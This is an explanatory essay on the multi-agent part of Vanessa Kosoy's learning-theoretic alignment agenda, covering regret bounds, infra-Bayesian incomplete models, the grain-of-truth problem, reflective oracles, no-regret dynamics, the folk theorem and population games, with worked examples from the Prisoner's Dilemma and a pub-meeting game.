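# Multi-agent learning theory in Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic alignment agenda

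## What did the 2018 agenda ask about agents that learn from each other?

The learning-theoretic agenda is a research programme in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Vanessa Kosoy, now at the Technion in Haifa, set it out in 2018. It aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, where intelligence means the ability to make choices that promote one's goals in an environment one does not fully know. Kosoy starts by establishing what performance an agent can and should be guaranteed to achieve, and treats a particular algorithm mainly as proof that the guarantee is attainable. The agenda is this rigorous because humanity may get only one attempt at very capable AI, and because experiments on weaker systems are hard to extrapolate without a theory. If an algorithm maximises the right goal, a proof that it performs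 well is also, to some extent, a proof that it is aligned.

Most of the agenda concerns a single agent interacting with its environment. Only a few sentences of the 2018 text discuss environments that contain other agents of the same kind, but they are relevant to the problem of how to guarantee that an agent does reasonably well in an environment at least as complex as itself. Kosoy called solving this problem a key step.

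### Learners, regret and two games

In this theory, a learning agent is an algorithm that takes an action, receives an observation and collects a reward in each round. At the start, it does not know how the environment turns actions into observations. It has a hypothesis class, which is the set of descriptions of the environment it can consider, and a policy, which is the rule that assigns an action to every possible history.

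Regret is how much less reward a learner received than the best policy in some comparison class would have received. In the simplest case, the comparison is with an agent that knew the true hypothesis from the start. A regret bound is an upper limit on regret that holds for every hypothesis in the hypothesis class, and useful bounds grow more slowly than the number of rounds, T. If regret is about √T, the learner falls short by about 100 units of reward over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and this average shrinks as T grows.

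Kosoy mostly works with a time discount γ, a number just below 1, so that a reward t rounds away counts γ^t times as much as one now. At γ = 0.99 the agent looks about 100 rounds ahead. As γ approaches 1, this horizon grows without limit, and the rewards lost during any fixed period of exploration become negligible. A hypothesis class is learnable if some family of policies, one for each γ, has regret that vanishes in this limit whichever hypothesis is true. Some classes are not learnable. For example, if one of two buttons leads to permanent bliss and the other to permanent misery, and the agent cannot tell which is which before pressing, no policy does well under both hypotheses. Kosoy calls an irreversible mistake of this sort a trap.

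Game theory describes the other half of the question. A game lists the players, their possible actions and the payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In a repeated game the same players meet round after round and see what the others did before. Two small games show most of what is at stake. The first is the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the row player's payoff written first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
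|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The second game is the meeting game, in which two friends choose a pub without consulting each other. Each has a favourite, but neither gets any value from drinking alone.

| | Friend goes to A | Friend goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| **Go to A** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Go to B** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. A single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma has exactly one, mutual defection, because defecting scores one point more whatever the other player does. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no player could do better without another doing worse. Mutual defection is not Pareto-efficient, because both players prefer 2 points each to 1 each. The meeting game has an equilibrium at each pub, both Pareto-efficient, and the friends disagree about which is better.

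A player's maximin payoff is the most that player can secure whatever the others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, which a player secures by defecting. When the game is repeated, players can use strategies with memory, which can create traps. The "Grim" strategy cooperates until the other player first defects, then defects forever. A learner that defects once against it to see what happens will never again earn more than 1 in a round.

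### Why an agent's hypotheses cannot contain its equal

The agenda starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a rational agent. AIXI assigns some probability to every computable environment, more to the simpler ones, and maximises expected reward. Because AIXI itself is not computable, none of its hypotheses can contain a second AIXI, and no guarantee covers a world that contains one. An agent that a real computer could run has the same problem. It has to be able to calculate with its hypotheses, so they must be simpler than the agent, while the universe, which contains the agent, is more complex than it. Kosoy called this problem irreflexivity.

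Kosoy (2023) illustrates the problem with two players in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a status report on the programme. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while Bob simulates her, the calculation never ends. Researchers who study learning in games call this the grain-of-truth problem. In learning theory, it is a nonrealizable problem, meaning that the true environment is not in the learner's hypothesis class.

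An agent that learns a broad class of environments well can still behave badly just outside it. David Matolcsi, who wrote an exposition of the theory, gives an example. Suppose action X always has a loss of 0 and action Y always has a loss of 1, and the agent's hypotheses all treat each round's observation as an independent random draw that depends only on the current action. The agent plays Y for as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches to X for good when the pattern first breaks. Under every hypothesis in the class, the pattern breaks almost at once, so the regret vanishes as γ approaches 1. But if the observations really do alternate, for example because they come from another player who habitually alternates, the agent incurs a loss of 1 every round forever.

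Learning theory usually relies on agnostic guarantees, which assume nothing about the environment and ensure only that the learner competes with the best of a given set of strategies. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) point out that this approach works in fairly simple settings but usually requires an impossible amount of data in reinforcement learning, where actions have lasting consequences.

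Kosoy's remedy in 2018 was to let hypotheses be incomplete. An ordinary hypothesis is one fully specified environment. An incomplete model fixes some features of the environment and leaves the rest open; formally it is a convex set Φ of environments, everything compatible with the features it fixes. The agent values a policy by the expected utility it would get in the worst environment in Φ. Later writing on the subject, under the name infra-Bayesianism, attributes the open choices to an imagined adversary, Murphy, who settles them to the agent's disadvantage. The 2018 definition calls a class H of incomplete models learnable if there are policies π*, one for each γ, such that for every Φ in H

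$$\lim_{\gamma\to 1}\Big(\max_{\pi}\min_{\mu\in\Phi}\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U_\gamma]\;-\;\min_{\mu\in\Phi}\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi^*_\gamma}[U_\gamma]\Big)=0.$$

Here μ is an environment and U_γ is the discounted utility. The first term is the best worst-case utility that an agent could reach if it knew Φ. The second is the utility the learner is guaranteed without knowing Φ. The difference between them must approach zero as the agent becomes more patient.

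In the meeting game, an incomplete model might be "my friend goes to pub A every second night", with the other nights left unspecified. This can be true however complicated the friend is, so the learner doesn't need to simulate the friend. Leaving a model incomplete also lets a finite model describe an infinite world. Kosoy suggested dividing the world's states into a finite number of cells, tracking only the current cell, and letting the adversary choose the exact state within it.

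### Games as a test of the remedy

In 2018, Kosoy treated the multi-agent question as a test that any fix for irreflexivity should pass, not as a separate line of research. The test was whether, when several such agents interact, the theory leads to a reasonable solution concept, meaning a rule for which outcomes of a game count as its solutions. Kosoy thought the answer was obvious for zero-sum games, but it was unknown for games in general.

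A two-player game is zero-sum when one player's gain is the other's loss. Every finite zero-sum game has a value v, which is the average payoff that the first player can guarantee and that the second can stop the first from exceeding. If both players are worst-case learners and are patient enough, the first earns at least v minus some small ε against any opponent, and the second earns at least −v minus ε. The first player's guarantee still holds if the second switches to a different policy, so the second can then earn at most −v plus ε. The same reasoning applies to the first player, so neither can gain more than 2ε by switching. As ε shrinks, the two learning policies therefore approach a Nash equilibrium without either learner having to predict the other.

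The 2023 status report attaches two conditions. First, both agents must have a source of randomness, so that they can choose lotteries over moves. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins a point if two coins show the same side and loses a point if they differ. Murphy knows the agent's policy, so choosing a definite side guarantees only −1, whereas a coin toss that Murphy cannot foresee guarantees 0. Second, each learner's hypothesis class must contain an incomplete model of the game that is correct about the states and the rules and leaves the opponent's choices open. If the class lacks this model, the opponent's play may contradict every hypothesis in it, and the guarantee then doesn't apply.

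The argument depends on one player's guaranteed payoff limiting what the other can get, which is no longer true in the meeting game. Suppose the friend who prefers pub A goes there with probability p. Their expected payoff is 2p if the other friend goes to A and 1 − p if the other friend goes to B. The smaller of these is largest when 2p = 1 − p, which gives p = 1/3 and a guaranteed payoff of 2/3. So if both friends are extremely cautious, each goes to their preferred pub only one night in three. They choose the less attractive pub more often to make up for the lower payoff of meeting there.

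If both friends play this way, they meet on four nights in nine, half of them at each pub, and each averages 2/3. This is not an equilibrium, because the friend who prefers pub A could average 4/3 by going there every night, since the other is there two nights in three. Both friends would do better in either of the equilibria where they settle on one pub, since even the one who gives way gets 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the maximin strategies do form an equilibrium, mutual defection, but it gives each player 1 when mutual cooperation would give each 2.

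The 2/3 is a guaranteed minimum, and an infra-Bayesian learner may earn more. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) notes that a learner with low regret on every model in its class also benefits when the environment is not hostile, because its average reward comes close to or exceeds the highest worst-case value among the true models. If the friend is at pub A every second night, and the learner's class includes that model, the guaranteed minimum rises to 4/3, the average of 2 and 2/3. *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, a post that works out one of Kosoy's ideas for repeated games, proves a similar statement for a specific algorithm. It also describes a player who always goes to the same pub. The other player learns to go there too, and both do better than they would by playing safe.

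All of this assumes that some true model of the other player guarantees more than the floor. If the other player is also learning, the first learner's actions partly determine which models of the other player are true, and the bounds do not determine what outcome the two players reach.

### Why the question matters for alignment

Kosoy's list of the interactions that matter has grown over the years. The central case is the AI and its user, because learning what somebody wants is already an interaction between two agents. The list also covers interactions among several users of one system, between an AI and a successor it builds or becomes, and among powerful AI systems if several exist side by side. The 2023 report adds a more speculative item, trade with agents that the AI can reason about but never meets. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding proposal,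 Kosoy names multi-agency as one of three main areas of work for the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, the group Kosoy runs with Alexander Appel.

In the 2018 agenda, Kosoy already addressed successor agents by proposing to treat self-modification as a game whose players are all the possible modified versions of one agent. The game's state includes which version is running, and only that version can move. Any theorem about learners in such games would then also apply to self-modifying agents. Kosoy thought it might be possible to assume that the versions cooperate perfectly, because a modification that changed the agent's goals would count as a trap, to be avoided by other means.

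### How strong are the guarantees?

Everything above depends on the worst-case guarantee for a single learner. Matolcsi judged that the general guarantees provable at the time were pretty weak, though better than the classical ones.

An example shows that the improvement is real. Suppose now that observing a 1 adds a loss of 10, on top of the loss of 1 for playing Y, and that the 1s appear exactly at the square-free positions (those whose number no square above 1 divides). A small learner cannot represent that rule, but it can represent "every fourth and every ninth observation is 0, and the others may be 0 or 1". Under this model Murphy could show slightly more 1s than the square-free pattern contains, but that would raise the loss by just under 0.6 a round, less than the 1 a round that Murphy would gain by luring the learner into playing Y. A policy that plays Y in response to the pattern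 therefore has lasting regret, and the guarantee rules it out.

The weakness appears when an agent does better than its models guarantee. In Matolcsi's story, an agent has learned that a hot stove burns. As long as the rest of its life is as bad as its models allow, touching the stove would push it below its floor, so a low-regret policy avoids the stove. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket, which is more luck than any of its models accounts for. It is now far enough above its floor that it can burn its hand without violating any bound. The same problem arises in the meeting game. If a learner's only model is that the friend may do anything, and the friend in fact always comes to the learner's favourite pub, then a policy that collects 2/3 a night has no regret, although the learner could have collected 2. A commenter on Matolcsi's post accepts that the bound allows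 this but doubts that natural algorithms would behave this way. An algorithm that picks a plausible hypothesis and follows the best policy for it would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile.

When Matolcsi wrote, Kosoy had not yet published any rates of learning for these agents. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gave them for bandits, problems in which the learner picks an option (an "arm") each round and nothing carries over to the next. Each arm has a set of possible outcome distributions, from which an adversary picks one. Regret over T rounds is T·V* minus the expected total reward, where V* is the best worst-case reward that any arm offers under the true model. Kosoy proved regret of about √T for a large family of such problems. Appel and Kosoy later studied a much wider range of decision problems and characterised which classes allow regret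 to grow as T raised to a power below 1. For one form of reinforcement learning with a finite number of states, they cut the growth from T^(2/3) to √T, using an algorithm too slow to run in practice. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studied a related setting, where a learner may predict several labels at once, and showed that the best possible number of mistakes in N rounds is constant, √N or N, up to logarithmic factors.

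Kosoy and Pathak then gave a polynomial-time algorithm for bandits with linear constraints where arms and outcomes each fill a ball. Its regret is about √T, the best possible up to logarithmic factors. They reached T^(2/3) mostly by themselves, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved it to √T. The result is hard to extend much further, because the problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes fill a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle, instead of a ball.

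The complaint has a good answer on rates and scope, but less of one on the stove example. The bandit and reinforcement-learning bounds still measure regret against the worst case, and a learner that gets lucky may still fail to take advantage of it. All four papers are about a single learner, and none proves where two such learners end up in a game like the friends' choice of pub.

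## What has the theory of learning in games already proved?

Economists were studying what behavior learners settle into in repeated games long before 2018. One body of work covers players who update their beliefs about each other by Bayes' rule, and the other covers players who hold no beliefs and adjust their play to keep their regret low. Both contain strong theorems, but those theorems need assumptions that a general-purpose agent cannot rely on.

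### Bayesian players and the grain of truth

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved the central Bayesian result in 1993. It concerns infinitely repeated games in which the players know their own payoffs and see every past move. Each player starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the strategies the others might be following, updates it after every round, and plays whatever maximises expected discounted payoff. The one demanding condition, called the grain of truth, is that each prior gives positive probability to how the others really behave. If it holds, then for every ε above 0, with probability 1 there is a time after which play looks almost exactly like an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which no player could gain more than ε by switching strategy alone.

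To see why, suppose Alice's prior gives probability w to Bob's true strategy. The total error of her predictions over all rounds is then at most proportional to log(1/w). This is finite even if w is one in a million, so her predictions of Bob become accurate. His predictions of her become accurate for the same reason. Two players who each respond optimally to nearly correct predictions are close to a Nash equilibrium.

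*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example in which the condition holds. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each player believes that the other will cooperate until some round t, or until somebody defects, and will defect from then on. If Alice expects Bob to stop cooperating in round 50, her best reply is to stop in round 49. Best replies are therefore always in the same family of strategies, and the two players end up either cooperating forever or, from some round on, defecting forever. The condition fails if the family also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Alice may then do better by defecting and later making peace, in case Bob is a forgiving tit-for-tat player, and no strategy in the enlarged family does both.

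The same thing happens with most classes of strategies. Mutual simulation never finishes, and Alice cannot give every possible strategy positive probability, because there are uncountably many. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why enlarging the class step by step doesn't help either. If Alice adds Bob's strategy to her hypotheses, her beliefs change, and so does her best reply, perhaps to something outside Bob's hypotheses. If Bob adds that reply to his hypotheses, his own best reply changes, and Alice's hypotheses no longer include his strategy. They need a class that already contains the best replies to beliefs about its members. Finding a large class of this kind is the grain-of-truth problem.

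### Nachbar's impossibility result and Norman's reply

John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that the difficulty goes beyond computation. Suppose the players restrict their beliefs to some set of strategies. To avoid assuming coordination from the start, Nachbar required that a set containing a strategy also contain simple variants of it, such as the same strategy with the two pubs swapped. He also required that the players be able to learn any play that strategies in the set generate, and that the set contain the players' best replies. For a large class of games, no set meets all three requirements.

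The class consists of games in which the highest payoff a player can guarantee by committing to one action is less than the lowest payoff an opponent can force on a player who responds optimally. The meeting game is in this class. Committing to either pub guarantees a friend only 0, because the other may go elsewhere, but even an opponent who randomises cannot push a friend who responds optimally below 2/3. The Prisoner's Dilemma is not in the class, because defecting guarantees 1, which is also the lowest payoff an opponent can force on a player who responds optimally.

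Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, explains the proof through what Nachbar called an "evil twin". If one friend's strategy is to go to pub A every night, the set also contains the twin strategy of going to pub B every night. When the other friend plays this twin, the first learns that the other is always at B, and from then on going to A is a mistake. Every strategy in the set has such a twin, so none is a good reply in every situation the players are supposed to be able to learn.

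Norman replies that the twin is behaving foolishly too, since it also spends every night alone and would change pubs if it were optimising. Convergence to equilibrium only requires players to learn the play that optimising players generate. Norman proves that this weaker kind of learning is enough, and that the impossibility then applies only to games where a player who commits to an action does badly even when the opponent is only pursuing their own interests. This excludes the meeting game (which economists call the battle of the sexes), because the best reply to a friend who goes to A is to go there too, which gives the first friend 2, well above 2/3. It also excludes many other coordination games. The impossibility still applies to matching pennies, where the opponent's best reply to a definite side wins the point every time. Norman's result for matching pennies covers only fairly impatient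 players, but a further result extends the impossibility to any degree of patience when all near-optimal play mixes every action.

In one of Norman's positive examples, two players in a coordination game begin with a uniform prior over all strategies that look back at most κ rounds, for a large enough κ, and learn to play an approximate equilibrium. Both players have to know κ. If they know only that the other's memory is finite, the proof fails, because there is no limit to how much new behaviour a strategy might still reveal.

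### Reflective oracles

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found a large class that contains its own best replies. Their construction uses an oracle, an imaginary device that a program can query for answers it could not compute itself. A query consists of a program, an input and a number p. The oracle returns 1 if the program outputs 1 on that input with probability above p, and 0 if the probability is below p. They call the oracle reflective because the program in the query may itself consult the oracle.

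The oracle avoids paradox because it may answer at random when the probability is exactly p. For example, a programmer could write a program that queries the oracle for the likelier of its own two outputs, 0 and 1, and then returns the other one. The oracle answers this query by tossing a fair coin, so the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is consistent with the oracle's answer. The oracle also determines what to assume about programs that never halt. Alice's program can therefore query it about Bob's without starting an endless simulation.

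The class of policies that programs can compute with such an oracle includes every ordinary computable policy and the best replies to beliefs about the class. When the players know the game, this supplies Kalai and Lehrer's grain of truth. If they must also learn the rules, a grain of truth is not enough. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one player in matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever while the other always plays heads. Under each player's prior, any departure from their routine very likely leads to zero reward forever, so neither experiments, even though the second player could win every round.

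Their main theorem therefore concerns Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for it for a while, and then draws again. This forces the agent to explore. If all agents use Thompson sampling in a computable game, known or unknown, then for every ε, the probability that each agent is within ε of its best reply approaches 1. The policies are limit-computable, meaning that a program can approximate them with guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, but there is no signal when they have settled.

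Agents can converge to an equilibrium without cooperating. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out that two Thompson samplers in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma may settle on permanent defection, since that is an equilibrium too. The outcome depends on their priors and on chance.

In the post *Attacking the grain of truth problem using Bayes Savage*, Kosoy responded that reflective oracles show the problem can be solved but are unlikely to lead to the final solution. There are many reflective oracles, and the theorems require all agents to use the same one. In the meeting game, one oracle can lead both friends to A, and another, equally consistent oracle can lead both to B, so friends who consult different oracles may fail to meet. Kosoy objects that the oracle "cheats" by choosing an equilibrium for every game in advance, when real agents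 would have to reach one by something like negotiation. Real agents would also need computable substitutes for the oracle, and there is no reason to expect only one kind of substitute.

### Do the follow-ups of 2025 remove the shared oracle?

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), including two of the original authors, returned to the construction in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. The announcement, *New paper on reflective oracles and grain of truth problem*, calls the paper basically a "journal version" of the 2016 work. The paper supplies a missing proof that ordinary Bayesian players in a known repeated game converge to approximate equilibrium when their beliefs cover the whole oracle class.

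Wyeth and colleagues also explain how the class avoids the impossibility results. Nachbar's theorem needs every randomised strategy in the set to have a deterministic counterpart, and some of the oracle strategies have none. Dean Foster and Peyton Young had raised another obstacle in 2001. If tiny random amounts shift the payoffs in matching pennies, a player is almost never exactly indifferent between heads and tails, so a rational player never randomises. The two players then cannot both predict each other and play well. Wyeth and colleagues reply that the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to make the two options exactly equal. The equilibrium therefore depends heavily on the oracle, which makes it matter more that everyone has the same one.

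Wyeth and colleagues concede that the assumption is hard to justify, but suggest it may suit agents that share a culture, or the parts of a single mind. Kosoy had thought the objection might be answered by finding a natural class of oracles in which anything computable with one oracle is at least approximately computable with any other. The 2025 paper doesn't find such a class, and it notes that every probability distribution over sequences is computable with some reflective oracle. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable and others aren't, so Kosoy's class would have to be narrower than the class of all reflective oracles.

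Meulemans and colleagues instead use agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, so an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Two copies of such an agent can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each expecting the other to choose as it does. If the agents' hypotheses include the true universe, they converge to a new kind of equilibrium in which each responds optimally to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. To satisfy this grain-of-truth condition, Meulemans and colleagues replace the reflective oracle with one that answers questions about a single universal predictor. But this oracle is tied to one prior, whereas a reflective oracle can serve agents with different priors, and it may not be unique even when the prior is fixed. Agents that rely on it have to share more than agents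 that use a reflective oracle, so neither follow-up meets Kosoy's objection.

### Learners that only minimise regret

The other approach requires much less of the players. The simplest form of regret, external regret, is how much higher a player's total payoff would have been if it had played the best single action every round against the moves the others actually made. Simple algorithms keep external regret to about √T over T rounds against any opponent, without a prior or any knowledge of the other players' payoffs.

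Where such players end up depends on the kind of regret. Imagine a mediator who draws a pair of actions from a known lottery and privately tells each player their own action. The lottery is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying, whatever they are told. It is a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker notion, if no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator and play one fixed action. In the meeting game, a fair coin flip that picks one pub for both friends is a correlated equilibrium. It gives each friend 1.5 on average, which no Nash equilibrium of the single round does.

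If every player's average external regret vanishes, the long-run frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. To approach the smaller set of correlated equilibria, the players' average internal regret must vanish. Internal regret measures what a player would have gained by replacing one action with another every time they chose it. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra gave a procedure for this in 1997, and Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell gave a simpler one in 2000. In both cases, the players' moves may never settle down even though the long-run frequencies approach the set.

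Nash equilibrium is harder to reach. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no smooth, deterministic dynamics reach it in all games if each player adjusts using only their own payoffs and everyone's current behaviour. They call such dynamics uncoupled. A player who cannot see the others' payoffs cannot distinguish a game in which everyone is responding optimally from one in which only that player is. The player must therefore keep the same behaviour in both, and in some games nothing then returns play to equilibrium after a disturbance. Later work, including Hart and Mas-Colell's own, showed that players who remember some past rounds and search at random can reach approximate equilibria without knowing each other's payoffs.

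For Kosoy's purposes there is a more basic problem, which is that external regret takes the other players' moves as given. Consider 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat:

| Learner's play | Really earns | Best fixed action against the recorded moves | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 200 | 300, by defecting | 100 |
| Always defect | 102 | 102, by defecting | 0 |

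The cooperator faces 100 recorded acts of cooperation, and defecting against each of them would score 3. But the opponent would not have kept cooperating with a defector, so defecting from the start would earn 3 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99. Because the measure holds the recorded moves fixed, it rates the learner with 102 points as having done perfectly and the learner with 200 as having done badly. Another of Kosoy's early posts, *Towards learning incomplete models using inner prediction*, notes more generally that the known guarantees for nonrealizable problems do not address long-term planning.

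The natural fix is to compare the learner's earnings with what the alternative would have earned, including the opponent's reactions. Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari studied this measure, called policy regret, in 2012. Under policy regret, steady defection against tit-for-tat has a regret of 98, as it should. The three researchers showed that a learner can keep policy regret low against opponents who remember only a fixed number of rounds, but not against all opponents with unlimited memory, because an opponent like Grim can punish a single defection forever.

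### When every model is wrong

*Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) surveys what happens to Bayesian learners who have no grain of truth. With enough data, their beliefs concentrate on the wrong models that fit best, meaning those with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence is the average amount by which the log-probability of the data under the truth exceeds that under the model. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only the probabilities 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 for heads. The learner becomes certain of 0.6. If the only options are 0.25 and 0.75, they fit equally well, and the learner swings forever between near-certainty of 0.25 and near-certainty of 0.75.

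In a game, the players' actions affect the data, so which model fits best depends on how they play. A Berk–Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player responds optimally to a belief concentrated on the models that best fit the data those strategies produce. It is a natural candidate for where learners with wrong models settle, although Esponda and Pouzo also cover cases where learning never converges.

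Such a resting point can be poor. For example, a learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma might consider only models in which the opponent cooperates with some fixed probability, independently each round. Under every such model, defecting earns one point more than cooperating, so the learner defects. A tit-for-tat opponent defects in return, and the model "my opponent never cooperates" fits every round after the first. The learner earns 1 point a round when it could have earned 2 by cooperating, and it never sees evidence against its model. Unlike the incomplete models in Kosoy's agenda, a best-fitting wrong model doesn't come with a guaranteed minimum payoff.

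### Why reaching equilibrium would not settle the outcome

Even a general proof of convergence to Nash equilibrium would leave most of the question open, because repeated games have so many equilibria. By the folk theorem, whenever a pattern of play gives each of two players an average payoff above their maximin payoff, some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game gives them the same average payoffs, provided they are patient enough. In this equilibrium, the players follow the pattern, and if one departs from it, the other holds them to their maximin payoff from then on.

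When two Grim players meet, a player who defects gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in every later round, a total loss of γ/(1 − γ), so cooperation is an equilibrium whenever γ is at least 1/2. The threat of punishment can also support lopsided bargains. Suppose Alice cooperates in every round while Bob cooperates in only 11 rounds out of 20. She averages 1.1 and he averages 2.45, but if both are patient, neither gains by breaking the pattern, because each would then get only 1 per round. The threat can also support wasteful outcomes. Two friends who meet on only half the nights, alternating between the pubs, average 0.75 each, which is still above their floor of 2/3.

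The folk theorem matters for Kosoy's agenda because the agenda's guarantees also concern the limit as γ approaches 1. If patient players converge to an equilibrium of the repeated game, we can conclude little more than that each gets at least their floor payoff.

### Agents that were not designed to match

In the post on reflective oracles, Kosoy argues that good behaviour towards other agents should follow from some broad capability that is also useful elsewhere. Otherwise we should expect AIs that can prove theorems and invent nanotechnology but do badly in games, which Kosoy thinks is possible but unlikely.

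The Bayesian theorems fall short of this standard because they require the players' beliefs to fit together from the start, through compatible priors, a known limit on memory or a common oracle. Kosoy also doubts that a reflective oracle would help with any realistic problem other than predicting agents that use one. No-regret learners need nothing in common, but they are not general-purpose agents, because their guarantee does not account for the lasting effects of their actions. Berk–Nash equilibrium allows agents to have different and mistaken models, but does not limit how much payoff they lose through those mistakes. None of these results guarantees a good outcome for two separately designed agents that can each plan ahead in a wide range of environments.

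## Which routes to equilibrium and cooperation has Kosoy proposed?

Kosoy's status report, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, splits the multi-agent question into two problems. One is to derive more of classical game theory from learning theory, beyond the zero-sum case that worst-case learners already handle. The other is to derive superrational behaviour from learning theory.

Superrationality is Douglas Hofstadter's name for cooperation between agents who reason alike. If Alice knows that Bob thinks exactly as she does, she can expect him to make the same choice as her in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They will then get 2 points each if they cooperate or 1 point each if they defect, so she should cooperate. Classical game theory rejects this argument because Alice's choice doesn't cause Bob's. A theory in which learners always reached the Nash equilibrium of the single round would lead them to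 mutual defection.

Kosoy's population games are meant to lead to classical equilibrium, and the work on copies of one agent is meant to lead to superrationality. A third proposal, logit equilibria, is an attempt to get cooperation using mostly classical tools.

### Population games

By the folk theorem, convergence to equilibrium in a repeated game guarantees little beyond maximin payoffs. Kosoy finds this guarantee uninteresting, because an agent can secure its maximin payoff by learning the game's rules, without learning anything about the other players. In earlier notes, Kosoy looked for a setting where patient agents still end up at an equilibrium of the single-round game.

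The solution is to replace the fixed opponent with a large population for each role in the game. In the meeting game, one population prefers pub A and the other prefers pub B, and every evening a lottery pairs each member of one with a member of the other. Agents remember their own past games but know nothing about their current partner, whom they will almost certainly never meet again. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this removes the incentive that sustains tit-for-tat. A lone defector in a population of tit-for-tat players meets a new partner every round and scores 3 every time, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

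The idea is nearly as old as Nash equilibrium. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* quotes John Nash's 1950 thesis, *Non-cooperative Games*, which describes a game whose participants are drawn at random from populations with stable average behaviour.

In Kosoy's most developed version, each agent dies with probability 1 − γ after each round, and a newborn with no memories replaces it. An agent whose utility is the sum of its lifetime rewards then has the same incentives as an immortal agent with time discount γ. Over time, the share of agents that have played exactly t rounds settles at (1 − γ)γ^t. About one agent in ten has played fewer than 10 rounds when γ = 0.99, and about one in a hundred when γ = 0.999.

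A fixed point is a mix of histories in each population that a further round of play, death and birth leaves unchanged. At a fixed point, an agent's opponents behave like independent draws from one unchanging distribution. The agent can learn this distribution easily by assuming that the next opponent will act like a randomly chosen past one, and after many rounds its choices are close to a best reply. If γ is close to 1, almost every agent has played enough rounds to reach this stage, so each population's average behaviour is nearly a best reply to that of the others. These averages form an ε-Nash equilibrium of the single round, and ε shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. A Bayesian or infra-Bayesian learner only has to include all the unchanging distributions among its hypotheses, so it doesn't need a grain of truth about how the others think.

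Fixed points exist whatever policies the agents follow. A small change in today's mix of histories makes only a small change in tomorrow's, because only very old agents might react sharply to it, and there are few of them. The fixed age distribution also makes the set of possible mixes compact, because it prevents the population from shifting toward ever older agents. By Schauder's theorem, a continuous map from a compact convex set to itself has a fixed point.

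A participant in Kosoy's research stream at a winter school for alignment researchers wrote out these proofs and planned to test whether infra-Bayesian learners do better than Bayesian ones in such games, but the write-up doesn't include that test. The proof also shows that if the other populations stay fixed, a single population's mix of histories converges to the same limit from any starting point. Any failure to converge must therefore come from populations adapting to each other.

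Whether the populations settle is an open question. The meeting game has a third equilibrium, in which each population goes to its favourite pub two nights in three and everyone gets an average payoff of 2/3. This equilibrium looks unstable for learners that respond to the frequencies they have seen. If a few more of those who prefer B happen to go to A, more of those who prefer A find it worth going there, which draws in still more of those who prefer B. Kosoy asked whether any or all fixed points attract nearby populations, whether nearly every starting point leads to a fixed point, and whether every Nash equilibrium corresponds to one.

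Evolutionary game theory, which also studies large populations, gives reason for caution. *Population games and deterministic evolutionary dynamics*, a survey of the field, presents a variety of examples of cycling and chaos. Kosoy's agents, by contrast, learn individually and die at a rate that does not depend on their success. In rock-paper-scissors, where evolutionary models may cycle, Kosoy argues that suitable infra-Bayesian learners must converge because the game is zero-sum. By continuity, the same should probably hold for nearly zero-sum games. This argument does not cover the meeting game or the Prisoner's Dilemma.

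Even a proof of convergence might not justify classical game theory, according to the 2023 report. Random pairing removes the threat of retaliation, but in the simplest version of the model all members of a population follow the same policy, so Hofstadter's argument for cooperation still applies. Kosoy also considered letting agents see part of their opponent's history. If they see all of it, they can use tit-for-tat again, punishing a partner for what it did to someone else, and the many equilibria of the folk theorem return. Kosoy conjectured that limiting what agents see or remember might instead force efficient outcomes.

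### Logit equilibria

In a logit equilibrium, players don't always choose the best reply. They choose better strategies with exponentially higher probability:

$$P(s)\;\propto\; e^{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[U(s)]}$$

Here U(s) is the total discounted payoff of strategy s against the other player's mixture of strategies, and the softmax parameter λ determines how strongly the player favours strategies with higher payoffs. At λ = 0 all strategies are equally likely, and at very large λ the player nearly maximises U.

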